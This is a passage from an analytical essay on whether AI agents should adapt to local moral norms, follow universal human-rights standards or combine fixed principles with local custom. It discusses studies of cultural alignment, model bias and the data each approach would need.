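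Their third objection is that moral views change through argument, and people can't argue with a model that has turned past judgments into a fixed standard. Many Americans once defended slavery, for example, and others had to argue against them before opinion shifted. Talat and colleagues therefore call this approach "populism without democracy".

Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey also publishes majority opinions without telling anyone to adopt them. They say that treating Delphi's outputs as prescriptions "requires additional arguments", which they don't provide. They also defend starting from conflicting judgments, because in reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, people revise both their judgments and their principles until they fit together.

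Delphi can be compared to a survey as long as people only read its verdicts. Justifying a robot that acts on those verdicts requires additional arguments. Jiang and colleagues also mention, without endorsing it, the idea that averaging many moral judgments might approach an objective truth, as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. But averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most people share.

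### The case for fitting in

The best argument for adapting to the local community is that designers are fallible too. Oliveira and colleagues, who trained agents on two groups' play in a cooking game, call for "intellectual humility" because people find it hard to appreciate the values of other cultures. Designers who overrule a community may be enforcing their own community's habits.

*Culture in the Code* (2026) describes how anthropologists once imposed outside categories on the communities they studied and mistook one culture's logic for a universal one. It argues that AI developers repeat the error when they align systems with "human" values that are really Western.

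A fixed standard can also become outdated. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) gives the example of the COVID-19 lockdowns. Before the pandemic, people considered it unacceptable to confine whole populations except in wartime, but many then came to see it as morally necessary. A machine fixed to the norms of 2019 would have condemned the lockdowns, rightly or wrongly, without considering the new circumstances.

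Even principles that seem safe may not be universal. The forum essay *Moral intuitions are surprisingly variable* describes a study by Barrett and colleagues, who told people in Los Angeles and nine other societies stories about accidental and deliberate harm. People in Los Angeles judged deliberate harm much more severely than accidental harm, but people in one Fijian society judged only by the outcome. A designer who assumed that everyone considers intentions when judging harm would have been wrong there.

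However, moral variation between societies doesn't show that each society's norms are right for it. One commenter on the essay points out that if some things are inherently more moral than others, there is a way to choose between competing intuitions. Humility is also a reason to doubt local majorities, since their own descendants have often judged them wrong.

Oliveira and colleagues don't defend unlimited adaptation either. The filters they suggest against learned prejudice could draw on the law and principles of the society where the agent works. But where local law and opinion both permit discrimination, the designer has to take the filter's standard from another source, and so is no longer relying on adaptation alone.

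### Who speaks for the community?

An instruction to follow local norms is clear only when local people agree on them. For example, the 23% of Tajikistanis who said that wife-beating is never justified are local people too.

A majority can overrule the people a norm restricts. Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women in a region think a wife should obey her husband. If men and women are equal in number, 60% of the population approves, although most women don't. A small minority has even less influence. If a group makes up 5% of the population, and 70% of everyone else approves of refusing to serve its members, overall approval is 66.5% even if every member objects. Collecting more data would make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't make the result fairer.

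A designer could give more weight to the people a norm affects most, or defer to elected representatives, courts or religious leaders, but each choice is a moral decision. Another commenter on *Moral intuitions are surprisingly variable* notes that people also disagree about how to combine their preferences, so no method of combining them is neutral.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, think the problem begins with how developers define a community. They argue that developers currently treat culture as fixed attributes, such as nationality, ethnicity or religion, and expect a model to become culturally aligned once it has enough data. Orlowski and colleagues compare culture to a fractal, a shape that shows new detail however closely one looks, so in their view no dataset could be complete.

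Orlowski and colleagues borrow an example from anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A wink and a twitch are the same eyelid movement, but only the wink means something. A robot trained on video could count eyelid movements and still not know when someone was joking with it. They therefore recommend choosing a narrow setting, studying what people in it mean by their behaviour, and judging a model by individual conversations instead of one overall score. For the robot waiter, this would mean studying certain restaurants in Jakarta instead of Indonesian culture as a whole.

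This is good advice for a designer who would otherwise rely on a national average, and it fits Yao and colleagues' finding that people's priorities depend on the subject. But Orlowski and colleagues don't test a system built this way. Closer study also wouldn't remove the disagreement. An ethnographer might explain what a norm of obedience means to a husband, his wife and his mother, but the designer would still have to decide whether the machine should enforce it.

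### One standard for everyone

A universal standard protects people whom the local majority would mistreat. The usual candidate is human rights, as set out in the Universal Declaration of 1948. It had broad support from the start, including from African, Asian and Latin American states. Southeast Asian, Arab and African organisations have since adopted their own charters, which Zhou and colleagues judge fundamentally similar on dignity, equality and basic freedoms. That makes it harder to dismiss human rights as purely Western, though governments that sign a charter don't always speak for their people.

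Zhou and colleagues tested whether less Western models are also worse on human rights. They had five older language models answer World Values Survey questions, then used three models to judge whether each answer violated a human rights charter. GPT-4's answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights 11.9% of the time, compared with 15.6% for BLOOM, the least Western of the five. The researchers conclude that representing more cultures increases the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs.

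Their own figures give only weak support for this. GPT-3.5, the most Western model, had almost the same violation rate as Qwen, one of the least Western (13.9% and 14.0%). BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. The judges also counted some descriptions as violations. When a model answered that governments fairly often prevent opposition candidates from running, they marked the answer as a breach of political rights, although a model can report an abuse without approving of it.

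Individual answers are stronger evidence that a model can repeat harmful norms. BLOOM and GPT-3.5 both agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time. One was the most Western model and the other the least, so removing non-Western data would not solve the problem.

Even a perfect list of rights isn't enough to determine what an agent should do in a particular place. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 requests for help from fictional people in over 80 regions who have rights they can't safely use. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between what someone is formally entitled to do and what they can actually do. For example, a stateless person may have a right to protection but risk detention by going to the police.

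The researchers gave the requests to 15 models without stating the obstacle, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower for giving advice the person could act on than for understanding their situation, with an average drop of 24%. The best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.41 for understanding and 4.17 for usable advice, but only 2.68 for avoiding social harm, such as punishment by the user's family or employer. The first two scores measure different things, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain. But the low scores for avoiding social harm suggest that a model's advice can support someone's rights and still put them in danger because it doesn't account for how local people will react.

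The universal standard has a practical weakness as well as a philosophical one, because an agent that rejects a harmful norm must still know about it. For example, if a woman asks how to leave a violent husband, a good answer depends on whether her parents would take her in or send her back to him.

### Fixed limits with local customs

A mixed view keeps some principles fixed and lets the agent adapt on everything else. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, divide behaviour into three tiers. The first covers surface matters such as language, formality and food, where the agent should do as local people do. The second covers real trade-offs between values, such as independence and family duty, where it should present the range of reasonable views. The third covers values that the agent should not adopt, however popular, because they violate a fixed "floor" of competence, accuracy, honesty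 and lawfulness.

They argue that harmful norms are too common to treat as exceptions. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. Because behaviour and opinion differ this much, the kind of data also matters. An agent that learned from observed behaviour would conclude that hitting children is normal, whereas one that learned from people's opinions might not.

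Critics may say that the floor is a product of Western thought. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a tradition, but reply that each part of it can be tested against something other than public opinion. For example, the facts determine whether a statement is accurate, and the speaker's beliefs determine whether it is honest. They say gender roles have no such test.

This reply doesn't address lawful discrimination, where the floor matters most. Suppose a country's law requires a wife to have her husband's permission to travel. A chatbot could apply that rule competently, accurately, honestly and lawfully. Kazeev and Phan clearly want the floor to rule out domestic violence and caste segregation, but they would need to add a principle of equal treatment to rule out lawful discrimination in general. That principle has no outside test of the kind they rely on, so designers would have to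 defend it on moral grounds.

Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues for building moral principles into an agent explicitly, because an agent that only learns from data will have good morals only if its data happens to be good. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016, was soon posting insults about feminism, and the company took it down the same day. Olson wants an agent to justify each moral norm it learns by tracing it to a first principle, such as the worth of a human being, and calls this the "norm grounding problem". Conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, have no such justification, so the agent can accept local practice.

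Olson also proposes a test in which researchers would train an agent on normal moral data, then on a version with the verdicts flipped. A well-grounded agent would change its verdicts on suits but not on killing. It would also reject supposed exceptions, such as a claim that harming people is fine in a coffee shop. A fully adaptable agent would fail because it would treat the flipped data as evidence of local norms.

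Olson takes seriously the objection that whoever writes the first principles is playing God, but answers that very abstract principles depend less on any one society. The choice of abstract principles still matters. If they include purity, an agent could treat the Sri Lankan norm against eating with the left hand as a moral rule that applies everywhere. It might also accept the exclusion of a minority that people consider unclean. If the principles include only harm and fairness, the left-hand norm counts as a convention and the exclusion as an injustice. Olson suggests several moral theories as possible foundations but doesn't choose between them.

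### What each position means for data

A designer who wants an agent to adapt fully to local norms needs data on every norm it may encounter, including the sensitive ones that researchers have had to leave out in some countries. The 150 everyday norms require the 57,750 ratings per society calculated earlier (385 per norm), with updates as norms change. To find out whether a minority objects to the majority's norms, the designer must sample that minority separately, because a random sample of 385 people would include only about 19 members of a 5% minority.

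A universal standard needs little regional data to set its principles, but it does need local facts, which can be easier to collect than opinions. Iranmanesh and colleagues had 57 people from 37 countries check 200 of their scenarios, and one well-informed person can often explain a travel ban or say how far away the nearest clinic is. Predicting how families or employers will react is harder and may require a proper survey. The designer would then use the data on local norms to predict people's behaviour, not to decide what is right.

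Under the mixed view, the designer needs opinion data mainly where the principles permit variation. The formula for excess risk can reflect this by leaving out the set $F$ of cases that the fixed principles decide:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{open}}(f)=2\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\,\left|\eta_Q(X)-\tfrac12\right|\;\mathbf{1}\{f(X)\neq f_Q^*(X)\}\;\mathbf{1}\{X\notin F\}\right].$$

In the earlier example, reversed verdicts on a tenth of cases lowered the imported agent's accuracy by six percentage points. If the fixed principles support the source region's verdict on half of those cases, the loss that matters is only three points. An agent that adapted completely would have no loss under the original formula, but would violate the principles in 5% of all cases.

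How much data the mixed view saves depends on the agent's job. Few of the 150 everyday norms, which cover things like crying at a party or reading a newspaper at the cinema, involve rights, so a robot waiter would need nearly as many ratings as under full adaptation. For a chatbot that answers 150 common questions about marriage and children, the principles might settle 50, leaving 100 that would need 38,500 ratings. The designer would still need to know what local people think about the 50 settled questions so that the chatbot's advice is safe to follow.
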